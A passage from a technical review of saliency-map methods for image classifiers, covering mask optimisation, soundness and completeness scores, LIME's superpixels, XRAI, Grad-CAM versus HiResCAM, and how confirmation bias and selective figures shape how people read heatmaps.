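Fong and colleagues kept the search but objected to adding up a probability, an area and a measure of raggedness, which have no common unit. Different weights give different masks, and there is no clear way to compare them. They therefore fix the area and look for

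$$m_a=\arg\max_{m\in\mathcal{M},\ \|m\|_1=a|\Omega|}\ \Phi(m\otimes x),$$

where $\Phi$ is now the class score, $m\otimes x$ is the picture with everything outside the mask blurred, $|\Omega|$ is the number of pixels and $a$ is the share of them that the mask keeps. They repeat the search for areas from 5% to 80% and report the smallest one that scores at least as high as the whole photograph.

The set $\mathcal{M}$ contains only smooth masks. To make one, the method places a soft-edged disc around each selected point and takes the largest value wherever discs overlap. Fong and colleagues prove that the resulting mask never changes faster than the edge of a single disc. The method has no smoothness weight to tune, but someone still has to choose the disc width.

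They say that any mask smaller than the one they report would produce a weaker response. By their own definition, this holds only for masks in $\mathcal{M}$, and only if the search finds the best one. The pixel subsets that Carter and colleagues found lie outside $\mathcal{M}$. A few scattered pixels might be enough for the network even when the smallest smooth mask covers most of the object.

In *NeuroMask*, Alzantot, Widdicombe and colleagues (2019) are unusually open that they smooth masks to get explanations made of "objects and object parts" rather than ungrouped pixels. They do this by penalizing abrupt changes in the slope of the mask. They then evaluate the maps by eye and conclude that the method explains the network's decisions well, because the maps cover the object and mark features such as the tyres of a car and the wings of a plane. However, the penalty is partly responsible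 for how the maps look, and a visual comparison cannot show how much it contributes.

### Completeness and soundness

The best defence of smoothness comes from *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (Gupta, Saunshi et al., 2022) and does not depend on how a map looks. The paper treats a map as a proof that the classifier gives an image a certain label. In logic, a proof system is complete if it can prove every true statement, and sound if it cannot prove a false one. Most heatmap tests measure only something like completeness, by keeping the marked pixels and checking whether the classifier still gives the same label. Passing such a test is weak evidence if the same method can find other pixels in the image that "prove" a different label.

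A mask search can often find a mask that supports a class to which the network gave almost no probability. Gupta and colleagues studied a network that gave a picture of a bird a probability of at least 0.99 for "bird" and at most 0.00001 for "frog". Their search still found a mask that raised the average probability of "frog" to about 0.71. This mask had a total variation (TV) penalty, so the penalty reduces the problem but does not remove it.

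To measure both properties, they rank the pixels by their map values and restore them in that order to a grey picture. Let $g(x,a,m)$ be the average probability of label $a$ during this process, which is the insertion score, and let $f(x,a)$ be the probability for the whole picture. Leaving out small constants that handle probabilities near zero, they define

$$\text{completeness}=\min\left\{\frac{g(x,a,m)}{f(x,a)},\,1\right\},\qquad \text{soundness}=\min\left\{\frac{f(x,a)}{g(x,a,m)},\,1\right\}.$$

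Completeness is low if the marked pixels support the label much less than the whole picture does, and soundness is low if they support it much more. A method has to produce a map for every label. Gupta and colleagues take the worst value across the labels for each image, then average these values over the images.

For one photograph, the network gave "desk" a probability of 0.67 and "desktop computer" 0.13. With a weak total variation (TV) penalty, the mask for "desktop computer" had an insertion score of 0.29, more than double the label's probability on the whole photograph, so its soundness was only about 0.44. A penalty ten times as strong lowered the insertion score to 0.15 and raised the soundness to 0.89. The worst completeness over the two labels fell only from 1 to 0.97.

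Their own method fills the hidden pixels from a randomly chosen photograph, which makes the task harder than grey or blur would. They tested it on 1,000 pictures from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The standard version enlarges a 56 by 56 mask to 224 by 224, while the version without upsampling sets every pixel separately. They also scored two maps that use neither the picture nor the classifier.

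| Map | Insertion | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard version | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| No upsampling | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| TV penalty a tenth as strong | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Fong and Vedaldi's method | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Blob in the centre | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Random numbers | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.69 |

Removing the upsampling lowered soundness from 0.84 to 0.58 and raised completeness only from 0.84 to 0.86. Gupta and colleagues conclude that upsampling and the TV penalty make it much harder to justify wrong labels, with only a small loss of completeness. This argument for smooth masks doesn't depend on human viewers or on the assumption that evidence should look natural.

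The loss of completeness isn't always small. With a different network and the full ImageNet, using both devices raised soundness from 0.19 to 0.75 but lowered completeness from 0.97 to 0.71. Smoothness also doesn't guarantee soundness. Fong and Vedaldi's method, which uses a TV penalty and upsampling, had a soundness of only 0.60, though Gupta and colleagues tested a slightly modified version.

### Whether a sound map shows what the classifier used

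A map of random numbers had a soundness of 0.69, well above the 0.58 of the mask without upsampling, because random pixels rarely provide strong evidence for any label. Soundness drops only when a map supports a label too strongly, so a method can score well by failing to find evidence. When Gupta and colleagues made their own method return the mask for the correct label whatever label they asked about, its soundness rose considerably and its completeness did not fall. They therefore suggest also measuring how well a method supports the less likely labels.

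Likewise, a search limited to smooth masks has fewer options than an unlimited one, so it will usually find weaker support for every label, including the wrong ones. Almost any limit would have this effect, even one unrelated to objects.

A theorem by Gupta and colleagues illustrates this. Their classifier adds up contributions from its inputs and gives one label if the total is positive and the other if it is negative. When the total is positive, someone could still "prove" the wrong label by selecting only the negative contributions. This becomes very unlikely if an explanation must consist of enough neighbouring inputs. The theorem holds when the inputs have been shuffled into random order, so that neighbours are unrelated.

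Suppose six neighbouring inputs contribute +3, −2, +2, −1, +3 and −2, for a total of 3. The three negative contributions alone sum to −5, which would support the wrong label, but each of the three runs of four neighbours sums to +2, which supports the right one. The theorem gives no reason to prefer one run over another. Each is a sound explanation, but it leaves out two of the six inputs the classifier used.

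Better soundness therefore shows that the method would have had trouble producing a similarly convincing mask for another label, not that the classifier used the smooth region. This is useful to know, because if masking a picture of a bird can make the classifier label it a frog, a mask that yields "bird" is poor evidence. Defending smoothness in particular would require comparing smooth masks with masks that are equally restricted in another way, such as masks built from fixed groups of scattered pixels. Gupta and colleagues varied the amount of smoothness but did not make that comparison. They recommend treating both scores as sanity checks, alongside other tests.

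The central blob raises a separate problem for the insertion score. The blob is the same for every photograph, label and classifier, yet it scored 0.74, as high as the standard version of Gupta and colleagues' method. They attribute the high score to photographers, who tend to put the object in the middle. When they tested this explanation by cutting a corner from each photograph, the blob's score fell to 0.62.

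But the standard method fell almost as far, to 0.64, and random numbers scored only 0.35. The crop measured 180 pixels on each side in a picture 256 pixels wide, so it still included the middle of the photograph. A blob also reveals one connected piece of the scene, which probably looks more like the network's training pictures than scattered pixels on grey do. A map may therefore score higher on insertion just because it is smooth. Based on this table, an insertion score of 0.74 does not show that a map contains any information about the classifier.

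### Networks that learn to draw masks

Searching for a mask takes hundreds of passes through the classifier for every photograph. Dabkowski and Gal trained a second network to produce the mask in one pass. It receives a photograph and the name of a class, and training adjusts its weights to minimize

$$-\log p_{\text{in}}+\lambda_1\,p_{\text{out}}^{\lambda_2}+\lambda_3\,\mathrm{TV}(m)+\lambda_4\,\bar m,$$

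where $p_{\text{in}}$ is the probability of the class when only the region inside the mask stays visible, $p_{\text{out}}$ is the probability when only the rest does, $\bar m$ is the average mask value and each $\lambda$ is a fixed number. The first two terms reward a mask if the classifier recognizes the class from the region inside it and fails to recognize it from the region outside. After training on 250,000 photographs, the network could produce more than a hundred masks a second.

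Many of these masks follow the outline of the object closely. A mask network can learn to produce such outlines even if the classifier uses only part of the object in each picture. Suppose a classifier relies on a dog's head in a third of the pictures, on its body in another third and on its legs in the rest, and the mask network can't tell from the photograph which part was used. The training loss is 1 if the mask misses that part, plus 0.1 for each part the mask covers. The average loss is $\tfrac23+0.1\approx0.77$ for covering one part, $\tfrac13+0.2\approx0.53$ for covering two, and 0.30 for covering the whole dog, so training will favour covering the whole dog.

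The network's design makes this solution easy to learn. Dabkowski and Gal used the U-Net, an architecture designed to segment medical images, and built it around layers already trained to recognize ImageNet objects. At first, they always supplied the correct class name during training, and the network learned to ignore the name and cover the dominant object in every picture. They fixed this by supplying a false name 30% of the time and rewarding an empty mask in those cases. The network then had to find the object that matched the name, but a good segmentation program could do that too.

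The results fit this account. In the ImageNet localization test, the masks had an error of 36.7% for a ResNet-50 classifier and 36.9% for GoogLeNet. A network trained on human-drawn boxes had an error of 34.3%. Placing a box in the middle of every photograph gave an error of 46.3%, which was better than two published attribution methods. Masks for ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet were also very similar, possibly because the two classifiers rely on the same regions or because both mask networks learned to outline objects. Masks for an older classifier, AlexNet, were larger, so the choice of classifier made some difference.

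Once trained, Dabkowski and Gal's mask network doesn't use the classifier. If someone replaced the greyhound classifier that relies on heads with the one that relies on watermarks, the mask would stay the same until they retrained the mask network. Even for the original classifier, the mask reflects what usually mattered in similar pictures. It is therefore least reliable when the classifier does something unusual, and those pictures are often the most interesting. Dabkowski and Gal acknowledge that their network may have its own biases, and they suggest studying these further.

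### Masks that belong to no classifier

Żołna, Geras and Cho (2018), in *Classifier-agnostic saliency map extraction*, went further and deliberately avoided tying the mask to a single classifier. They trained a mask network against a changing pool of classifiers, which were also trained on masked photographs. If the mask hid a dog's head, a classifier could learn to recognize the dog by its legs, and the mask network then had to hide the legs too. This continued until the mask covered everything that any classifier might use, which in most photographs includes most of the object.

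For comparison, they trained the same mask network against one fixed classifier. Neither version had a TV penalty.

| Mask network trained against | Total variation of the masks | Localization error |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed classifier | 7,000 | 53.5% |
| A changing pool of classifiers | 2,500 | 36.1% |

The masks became smoother and fitted the objects better when they were no longer specific to one classifier. This is strong evidence against treating smoothness or a close fit to the object as a sign of faithfulness. The ragged masks may not have been faithful, though, because training with a fixed classifier also let the mask network learn adversarial patterns against it, and these patterns probably caused some of the raggedness.

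Żołna and colleagues want to find all the evidence in a picture and do not claim to explain one classifier. For their purpose, "the strong dependence on a given classifier" is a problem, so they remove it. A doctor who wants to see every sign of disease in a scan may want the resulting map, but an engineer who wants to know why one classifier failed needs that dependence.

Phang, Park and Geras (2020) note in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability* that masks trained on a pool of classifiers serve a different purpose from masks trained on one classifier, and may be inadequate for interpreting that one. Yet they selected their best design by localization error, which was again lower for the pool (33.4%) than for the single classifier (35.7%). Ranking methods this way tends to favor the one that reveals less about the classifier in use.

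The mask network has just two convolutional layers and takes the internal activations of a ResNet-50 as input. With ten training pictures per class, its localization error was 38.5%, compared with 35.8% after full training. The object's location must therefore be easy to extract from the classifier's later layers. But a classifier can contain information about where an object is without using that region to choose its label, and a network trained to locate the object will find it in either case.

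This design also explains why the masks pass the randomization test. The mask network takes its input from the classifier's layers, so randomizing those layers changes its input, and almost any program would produce a different picture from different input.

Phang and colleagues do not give their network a class label, because users often want an explanation without knowing the correct label. The network therefore produces one mask per photograph. When Gupta and colleagues tried it on pictures of elephants and zebras together, the mask covered both animals whichever label they asked about. Using one mask for every label also helped the network in their Imagenette test, where its soundness of 0.84 equalled that of their own method.

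### Explainers that encode the answer

In Dabkowski and Gal's method, the classifier stays fixed while the mask network learns. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, criticize this because a fixed classifier was not trained on masked images and may respond to them unpredictably. They find a different fault in methods that jointly train a selector, which picks out pixels, and a predictor, which predicts the label from those pixels. Because both networks are trained to make the predictor accurate, the selector can encode the label in the positions it picks, as in the text systems that Jacovi and Goldberg studied.

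One such method, L2X, had to explain each handwritten digit by selecting a single pixel, and the predictor then classified the digit correctly 96.0% of the time. The brightness of one pixel can't contain that much information, so the pixel's position must have conveyed the answer. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and ten positions are enough to encode the ten digits.

Jethani and colleagues prove that, under common conditions, the best strategy is to encode the label in the choice of pixel. The ideal selector never picks more than one pixel when the picture determines the label, there are at least as many pixels as classes, and the penalty grows with the number of selected pixels. A penalty meant to keep explanations short therefore rewards this encoding.

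Smoothness does not prevent this. Depending on the class, a selector could place a soft disc in one of ten positions, or outline the digit neatly and shift the outline slightly left or right. The map would look sensible, but the predictor could read the class from the shift. Żołna and colleagues' training offers less opportunity for such a code, because their mask network is trained to confuse the classifiers rather than help them. Phang and colleagues also reward the mask when the classifier succeeds on the visible part, and their classifier keeps learning from masked pictures, so their two networks could in principle develop such a code.

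Joint training can also drop real evidence from an explanation. Jethani and colleagues describe a hospital model that relies on a heart scan if a blood test for heart injury is abnormal and on a chest X-ray if it is normal. The selector can pick only the relevant scan, and the predictor infers the blood result from that choice. The blood test then never appears in the explanation, although it influenced every case.

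Their remedy, EVAL-X, checks the selected pixels with a third network trained independently of the selector. This network learns to predict the label from images in which each pixel is hidden with probability one half. Because the visible positions were random during training, they carried no information about the class. Given one pixel of a handwritten 7, the network can use only that pixel's brightness and would usually fail to identify the digit.

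## Object outlines borrowed from superpixels and coarse grids

In a mask method, the classifier's output at least influences where the edge of the mask falls. Other methods divide the photograph into regions before they run the classifier, then score each region. The classifier affects the scores but not the outlines, which make the map look like a dog.

### How LIME scores a photograph

The best known of these methods is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* It needs only a classifier's inputs and outputs, so it works with any classifier. For a photograph, the procedure has five steps:

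1. A segmentation algorithm divides the photograph into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels.
2. LIME makes many copies of the photograph and greys out a random selection of patches in each.
3. The classifier computes the class probability for every copy.
4. LIME fits a linear model that predicts this probability from which patches are visible.
5. It paints every pixel in a patch with that patch's coefficient.

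The fit in step 4 minimizes

$$\sum_{z}\pi(z)\Big(f_c(x_z)-w_0-\sum_k w_k z_k\Big)^2,$$

where $z_k$ is 1 if patch $k$ is visible and 0 if it is grey, $x_z$ is the altered photograph, $f_c$ is the class probability and $w_k$ is the coefficient of patch $k$. The weight $\pi(z)$ is larger for copies that are closer to the original. Ribeiro and colleagues also limit how many patches can have a coefficient, and used ten in their photographic examples. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) gives LIME's default settings as 50 superpixels and 1,000 altered copies.

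LIME's default segmentation algorithm, Quickshift, groups pixels into patches by colour and position. It doesn't use the classifier, so the patches are the same whichever classifier is being explained. All the pixels in a patch share a score, so the heatmap can change colour only at the patch boundaries, which Quickshift sets.

### A watermark inside a dog-shaped patch

Suppose a classifier recognizes greyhounds only by the kennel club's watermark, which this time covers 100 pixels of the dog's flank. The segmentation algorithm has put the whole dog, 5,000 pixels, into one superpixel. The probability of "greyhound" is 0.9 when the watermark is visible and 0.1 when it is grey. LIME's linear model is then

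$$p = 0.1 + 0.8\,z_{\text{dog}},$$

and every other coefficient is zero. The whole dog lights up, although 4,900 of the 5,000 highlighted pixels, or 98%, are irrelevant to the classifier.

The linear model fits perfectly, so checking its fit would not reveal the problem. Making more altered copies would not help either, since the dog and the watermark always disappear together. A classifier that relied on the dog's head and gave the same two probabilities would get the same map.

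The result changes if the segmentation algorithm happens to draw a line through the watermark, leaving half of it on the dog and half on a patch of wall. Suppose the classifier needs both halves, each patch is visible half the time, and all the copies count equally. The best linear fit is

$$p \approx -0.1 + 0.4\,z_{\text{dog}} + 0.4\,z_{\text{wall}}.$$

Each patch now has half the earlier coefficient, and the heatmap also highlights the wall. The model accounts for only two thirds of the variation in the probability because it adds up separate effects, so it cannot represent the classifier's need for both patches at once.

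Real examples contain the same ambiguity. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a picture of an acoustic guitar that Google's Inception network had labelled "electric guitar". They concluded from the highlighted patches that the fretboard had caused the mistake and that the network was not behaving unreasonably. The cause may well lie in those patches, but the map can't separate the frets from the strings or anything else inside them. Ribeiro and colleagues also acknowledge that if a model labels every sepia photograph "retro", hiding patches cannot explain why, because the tint covers the whole picture.

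### The same classifier with different segments

If the outlines come from the segmentation algorithm, changing the algorithm should change the map even when the classifier stays the same. Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*. They trained a ResNet-50 to detect malaria parasites in images of blood cells, and it reached 96.4% test accuracy. For 85 infected cells that it classified correctly, they compared LIME's top-scoring superpixel with a region that people had marked as relevant. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard coefficient, which is the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover, so 1 means a perfect match.

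| Segmentation algorithm | Mean overlap with the human-marked region |
|---|---|
| Quickshift, LIME's standard version | 0.52 |
| Felzenszwalb | 0.86 |
| Quickshift, tuned | 0.89 |
| SLIC | 0.96 |
| Compact Watershed | 0.98 |

Schallner and colleagues conclude that fitting the segmentation to the task improves LIME's explanations. However, they had tuned the segmentation algorithms to maximize the same overlap that the table reports, so the table shows how much tuning can raise a map's plausibility. For Quickshift, tuning raised the score from 0.52 to 0.89 with no change to the network. The highest scores are also surprisingly high for a single small patch compared with a hand-marked region. The calculation may have counted background pixels outside both regions as agreement, in which case a small patch would score well almost anywhere.

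In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) used LIME to explain a ResNet-50 that sorts scanned documents by type, such as invoices, budgets and forms. They compared superpixels with a plain grid and with boxes that text-recognition (OCR) software had drawn around the text. To measure consistency, they ran LIME repeatedly on the same document, with new randomly altered copies each time, and computed the rank correlation between the results. They also recorded how much of the variation LIME's linear model explained ($R^2$) and the insertion and deletion scores.

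| Segments | Consistency | $R^2$ | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Text boxes | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| 4 by 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |

The plain grid was the most consistent, although it ignores the page's content. LIME has only 16 coefficients to estimate for it, and Telnoff and colleagues found that consistency fell as the number of segments grew. When they added a grid of 30 by 10 cells to the text boxes, consistency dropped to 0.615, below the figure for SLIC. High consistency therefore shows that LIME has estimated its coefficients precisely, but it could also do so for the dog-shaped patch, and the map would still be 98% wrong.

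The text boxes did best on the other three measures, but part of their lead may come from the design of the test. When Telnoff and colleagues added the rest of the page as one extra segment, the insertion score fell from 0.764 to 0.179 with the same boxes and classifier. Without that segment, the rest of the page probably stayed visible throughout, which would have made the documents easier to recognize.

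The choice of segments also affected whether LIME exposed a known fault. Many documents in this dataset carry identification codes that reveal their type, and earlier researchers had found that covering the codes lowers classifiers' accuracy. Telnoff and colleagues checked 60 documents, and in 15 of them LIME with text boxes ranked the code as the most important region. With SLIC, the code was among the top five segments in only five of those 15, and its average rank in the other ten was about 39, so an analyst using SLIC would probably have missed the fault.

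Telnoff and colleagues say that SLIC dilutes the code's importance by merging it with the surrounding paper. The watermark example suggests that merging alone doesn't explain the loss. Greying out the merged segment also removes the code, so the segment should keep its full coefficient. But a code split across several segments would lose importance, and so might any segment when the linear model fits as badly as SLIC's did. The count is also biased because it starts from documents in which the text boxes had already found the code, so it can't measure how often superpixels find a code that the boxes miss.

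*Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality More Than the Choice of Perturbation-based XAI Method* is the most systematic comparison for ordinary photographs. In it, Pihlgren and Främling (2024) tested more than 300 combinations of settings on three ImageNet networks. They removed pixels in the order given by the map, once from the least important and once from the most important, and took the difference between the average class probabilities in the two runs. With thousands of random copies per photograph, LIME and three rival formulas for computing importance scores all averaged between 24.0% and 25.8% on this measure. The segmentation and the blending of importance scores across segment borders both had significant effects. Researchers had usually presented the formula as the important part of a method.

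The formula did matter when there were few copies. With 50 random copies, LIME scored 6.8% and two simpler averaging formulas scored 16.0%. There were up to 49 segments, so LIME had to estimate as many as 50 numbers, including the intercept, from 50 measurements.

### Averaging pixel scores over regions

Some methods compute a score for every pixel and group the pixels afterwards. Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019) designed *XRAI* this way because they found integrated gradients unreliable for single pixels. In one test, they used two-pixel pictures and functions that reached 1 only when both pixels had the right brightness. Both pixels were equally important, but integrated gradients sometimes gave one of them a score of zero. The two scores still added up to 1, so the pair's total was reliable even when the individual scores were wrong.

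XRAI divides the photograph with Felzenszwalb's algorithm at six scales, which gives many overlapping segments. It widens each segment by 5 pixels to include the edges of objects, and computes integrated gradients from a black and a white reference image. Starting with an empty mask, it repeatedly adds the segment with the highest integrated-gradients score per unit of area. It ranks the segments by the order in which it adds them.

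XRAI takes its candidate segments from an algorithm whose boundaries, according to Kapishnikov and colleagues, typically follow the edges in the photograph. They also say that nothing in XRAI explicitly favours segments that match human perception, which is true of the step that chooses among the candidates. Using six scales makes the result less dependent on any one setting, but the outlines still come from the photograph.

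XRAI's segments fit the object much better than Grad-CAM's heatmaps, but gave little or no advantage in finding the regions the network needed to classify the image. On a localization test, XRAI scored 0.836 and Grad-CAM 0.742. The two were almost equal on a second test, which starts from a blurred photograph, restores the regions in ranked order and tracks the classifier's probability for the class. XRAI scored 0.749 against Grad-CAM's 0.760 for ResNet-50, and 0.720 against 0.703 for Inception.

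Both methods scored well above integrated gradients, which reached 0.575 and 0.601 with the same two reference images. However, the test favours connected regions because it measures progress by the compressed file size of the partly restored picture, and scattered pixels take more space to store than a connected patch. Kapishnikov and colleagues chose file size partly because counting pixels would penalize connected regions, and they note in support that people find cluttered displays harder to read.

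In *A Super-pixel-based Approach to the Stable Interpretation of Neural Networks*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use a simpler method. They compute the gradient for every pixel and replace it with the average over its superpixel $S$:

$$h_i=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j\in S}\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial x_j}\qquad\text{for every pixel } i \text{ in } S.$$

If four pixels have gradients of 8, 0, 0 and 0, all four get a score of 2. If two pixels have gradients of 5 and −5, they each get a score of 0, even though the network is sensitive to both.

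Gong and colleagues want maps that stay similar when someone retrains the network on different data. They prove that averaging can never move a map further from the map of an ideally trained network. If $d$ is the difference between the two maps and $\bar d$ is the same difference after averaging, then

$$\|d\|^2-\|\bar d\|^2=\sum_S |S|\,\mathrm{Var}(d_S)\ge 0.$$

This holds for any grouping of the pixels, even a random one, because the ideal map is averaged too. If the whole photograph were one group, both maps would be a single flat colour, so they would agree very well but contain no information about location.

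The maps of separately trained networks became more alike in the experiments. Some of the similarity must come from the shared outlines, since both networks received the same superpixels for each photograph. Gong and colleagues note that stability matters less for debugging, where the map should describe one particular network. Averaging could hide real differences like those Carter and colleagues found between two networks of the same design.

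To measure how much faithfulness the maps lost, Gong and colleagues scored them on 200 ImageNet photographs. They also grouped the pixels into squares and into random sets, keeping the number of groups the same. The table gives their results for plain gradients, in percent. The last column is the correlation between the scores of randomly chosen regions and the drop in probability when those regions are hidden.

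| Unit | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Correlation (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pixel | 14.0 | 54.2 | 27.9 |
| Superpixel | 13.8 | 62.9 | 27.2 |
| Square | 21.4 | 58.0 | 26.8 |
| Random group | 23.0 | 42.9 | 24.1 |

Superpixels worsened deletion scores only slightly. Among the four gradient methods tested, integrated gradients had the largest loss, from 11.3 to 13.4. The gain in insertion is harder to interpret, because squares also improved that score while making deletion much worse. As with the central blob, insertion scores seem to improve when the pieces are connected. The loss also grows with the size of the superpixels, and Gong and colleagues recommend dividing an ImageNet photograph into 1,000 to 2,000 of them, compared with LIME's default of 50.

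### The enlarged grid in Grad-CAM

The shape of a Grad-CAM map also comes partly from the method, even though Grad-CAM doesn't use a segmentation algorithm. On VGG-16, each cell of its grid covers 16 by 16 pixels of the photograph. Selvaraju and colleagues enlarge the grid by bilinear interpolation, which blends each cell's value gradually into the next, so a single active cell becomes a soft blob about 32 by 32 pixels. The blob would have the same shape whether the cell had responded to a dog's nose or to a letter in a watermark. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge that the coarse map of a cat does not show why the network predicted "tiger cat". Kapishnikov and colleagues call Grad-CAM's smoothness a side effect of enlarging the grid.

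Draelos and Carin (2020) found another problem, which arises before the enlargement. In *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, they show that Grad-CAM can highlight places that the network did not use. If $A^f$ is the $f$-th grid of activations in the last convolutional layer and $Z$ is the number of cells, the two methods compute

$$\text{Grad-CAM}=\sum_f\Big(\frac1Z\sum_i\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_i^f}\Big)A^f,\qquad \text{HiResCAM}=\sum_f\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^f}\odot A^f.$$

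Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the whole grid before multiplying, while HiResCAM multiplies cell by cell.

An invented network with one grid of four cells shows the difference. Its class score is a weighted sum of the activations, so the gradient at each cell is that cell's weight. The weights average 1, so Grad-CAM reproduces the activations.

| Cell | Activation | Weight | HiResCAM | Grad-CAM |
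|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's head | 3 | 4 | 12 | 3 |
| Book | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Wall | 1 | −2 | −2 | 1 |
| Floor | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The score is 10, and the HiResCAM column shows how much each cell contributed to it. Grad-CAM marks the book as strongly as the head, although the book has no effect on the score. It also marks the wall as faint positive evidence, but the wall lowered the score.

This fault affects only some networks. Draelos and Carin show that HiResCAM is exact if only one fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer. Many common networks, including standard ResNets and DenseNets, also average each grid before that final layer. Every cell in a grid then has the same gradient, so Grad-CAM, which averages the gradients, gives the same map as HiResCAM. For networks such as VGG-16, which end in several fully connected layers, neither method is guaranteed to be exact.

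To compare Grad-CAM with HiResCAM, Draelos and Carin therefore used versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without the averaging step. They showed crowd workers pairs of maps from the ResNet for 250 combinations of photograph and class. The workers more often judged Grad-CAM's highlights to be rounder in all 20 classes, bigger in 16, and more focused on the named object in 18. For sofas, they chose Grad-CAM's map as more focused 80% of the time and HiResCAM's 13%. Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped slightly better with human-drawn outlines. Grad-CAM thus did better with viewers and on localization scores, although its maps were provably less accurate for this network.

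The errors can also make a network look worse than it is. In two chest scans, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall, as if the network had based its lung findings on them, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

HiResCAM's guarantee applies to the cells of the last convolutional layer. The map still needs enlarging, and it doesn't show which pixels activated a cell. HiResCAM also explains the raw class score, so terms that cancel in the softmax can distort the map. Because HiResCAM's maps had low overlap with the objects, Draelos and Carin infer that their networks partly used backgrounds. They may be right, but maps for a network that used only the heads of animals would also have low overlap.

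### The case for regions

A map of single pixels may not reflect how a network uses an image any better than a map of regions does. Schallner and colleagues point out that a pixel is an artefact of digital imaging and means nothing by itself. Pihlgren and Främling add that most of the information in an image lies in the relations between many pixels, so changing one pixel is unlikely to affect the output much.

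Grouping also makes the calculation feasible. Fitting a linear model requires at least as many altered copies of the image as there are numbers to estimate, which is 51 for 50 superpixels but 50,177 for the separate pixels of a photograph 224 pixels square. In 2016, LIME already took about ten minutes to explain one prediction by Inception. Averaging also reduces noise. If the errors in 100 pixel scores are independent, the error in their average is typically a tenth as large.

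The strongest argument for borrowed outlines is that a good segmentation can match the units a classifier uses. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME's faithfulness on text classifiers that used at most ten words per review, and LIME recovered more than 90% of those words. In that test, LIME switched words on and off, and the classifiers also took words as inputs, so the units matched. Gong and colleagues found that superpixels beat squares on all three of their measures, which suggests that the networks' evidence follows the contents of a photograph better than it follows a grid. In AttributionLab, a set of tests with networks whose evidence is known in advance, whether LIME passes depends on the segmentation.

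Large regions can also be enough to expose a serious fault. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in front of snow and no husky did. They showed 27 people its predictions, first without explanations and then with LIME maps. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3. LIME could separate the snow from the animal because snow fills whole superpixels, but it can't separate a small watermark from a dog's flank.

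Users rarely know in advance which units suit a classifier. *Predicting and Explaining Mobile UI Tappability with Vision Modeling and Saliency Analysis* (2022), which applied XRAI to app screens, warns that summarizing scores by region may leave out important details. In *LIMEcraft*, Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek (2021) report that automatic superpixels fail on partly covered objects, noisy pictures, and patterns such as zebra stripes. Their tool lets users draw the segments themselves. This can keep separate objects apart, but the outline on the map then comes from the user. A doctor who draws around a skin lesion will see a lesion-shaped highlight if anything inside the line matters to the classifier.

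LIMEcraft also lets users edit a region or divide it further. When Hryniewska and colleagues recoloured a mole, the classifier's prediction changed from "melanocytic nevi" with a probability of 55% to a benign keratosis with 99.8%. The map of the original picture could not have shown how much colour mattered. In the watermark example, a user could divide the dog into 50 pieces of 100 pixels each and run LIME again. The map would then highlight only the few pieces that overlap the watermark. But smaller pieces require more queries, and hiding one may have no effect if the classifier can use the same evidence elsewhere in the picture.

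## How people read heatmaps: confirmation bias

A person who sees the outline of a dog in a heatmap may conclude that the dog explains the label, even though a segmentation algorithm can produce that outline. The person has usually read the label already and expects the classifier to have used the dog. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek out and accept information that supports an existing belief and to disregard information that contradicts it. *Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match* (2023) cites a psychology review whose title describes the bias as "a ubiquitous phenomenon in many guises".

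*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) describes several forms of confirmation bias among doctors. Some doctors search only for findings that would support their first diagnosis. In one study, 13% of psychiatrists searched this way, which made them more likely to reach a wrong diagnosis. Other doctors notice conflicting findings but give them too little weight. Others become more confident because a colleague agrees, even when the colleague is also wrong.

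The same habits can affect a typical comparison of heatmaps. A paper prints a photograph of a greyhound, the label and the maps from three methods. The reader looks for the dog, sees that most of the colour in the third map falls on it, counts this as a success for that method and sees no reason to check further. If most of the colour had fallen on the wall instead, the same reader would have wondered whether the method was faulty or the classifier had learned a shortcut.

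This uneven checking does harm even if every check is perfect. Suppose that, at the invented rates used earlier, 50 of 100 maps are faithful, and that 35 of the faithful maps and 30 of the unfaithful ones cover the object. A viewer accepts these 65 object-shaped maps without testing them and tests the other 35. The viewer catches 20 unfaithful maps this way but still accepts 80 maps, 30 of which are unfaithful. Because the viewer finds unfaithful maps only among the odd-looking ones, experience seems to confirm that unfaithful maps look odd.

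### Selected examples and colour scales

A figure can mislead even an unbiased reader, because the author chose which photographs to show. Suppose a method produces a good-looking map for one photograph in five. An author who tries 30 photographs can expect about six good-looking maps, which is enough for a figure. The chance that six randomly chosen photographs would all produce good-looking maps is $0.2^6$, or about 1 in 16,000. A reader who takes the examples as typical will greatly overrate the method, even after studying each map carefully.

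The author may have sincerely left out the odd maps because they looked like mistakes. The selection then comes from the author's own confirmation bias, but even a more sceptical reader can't correct for maps the author never printed.

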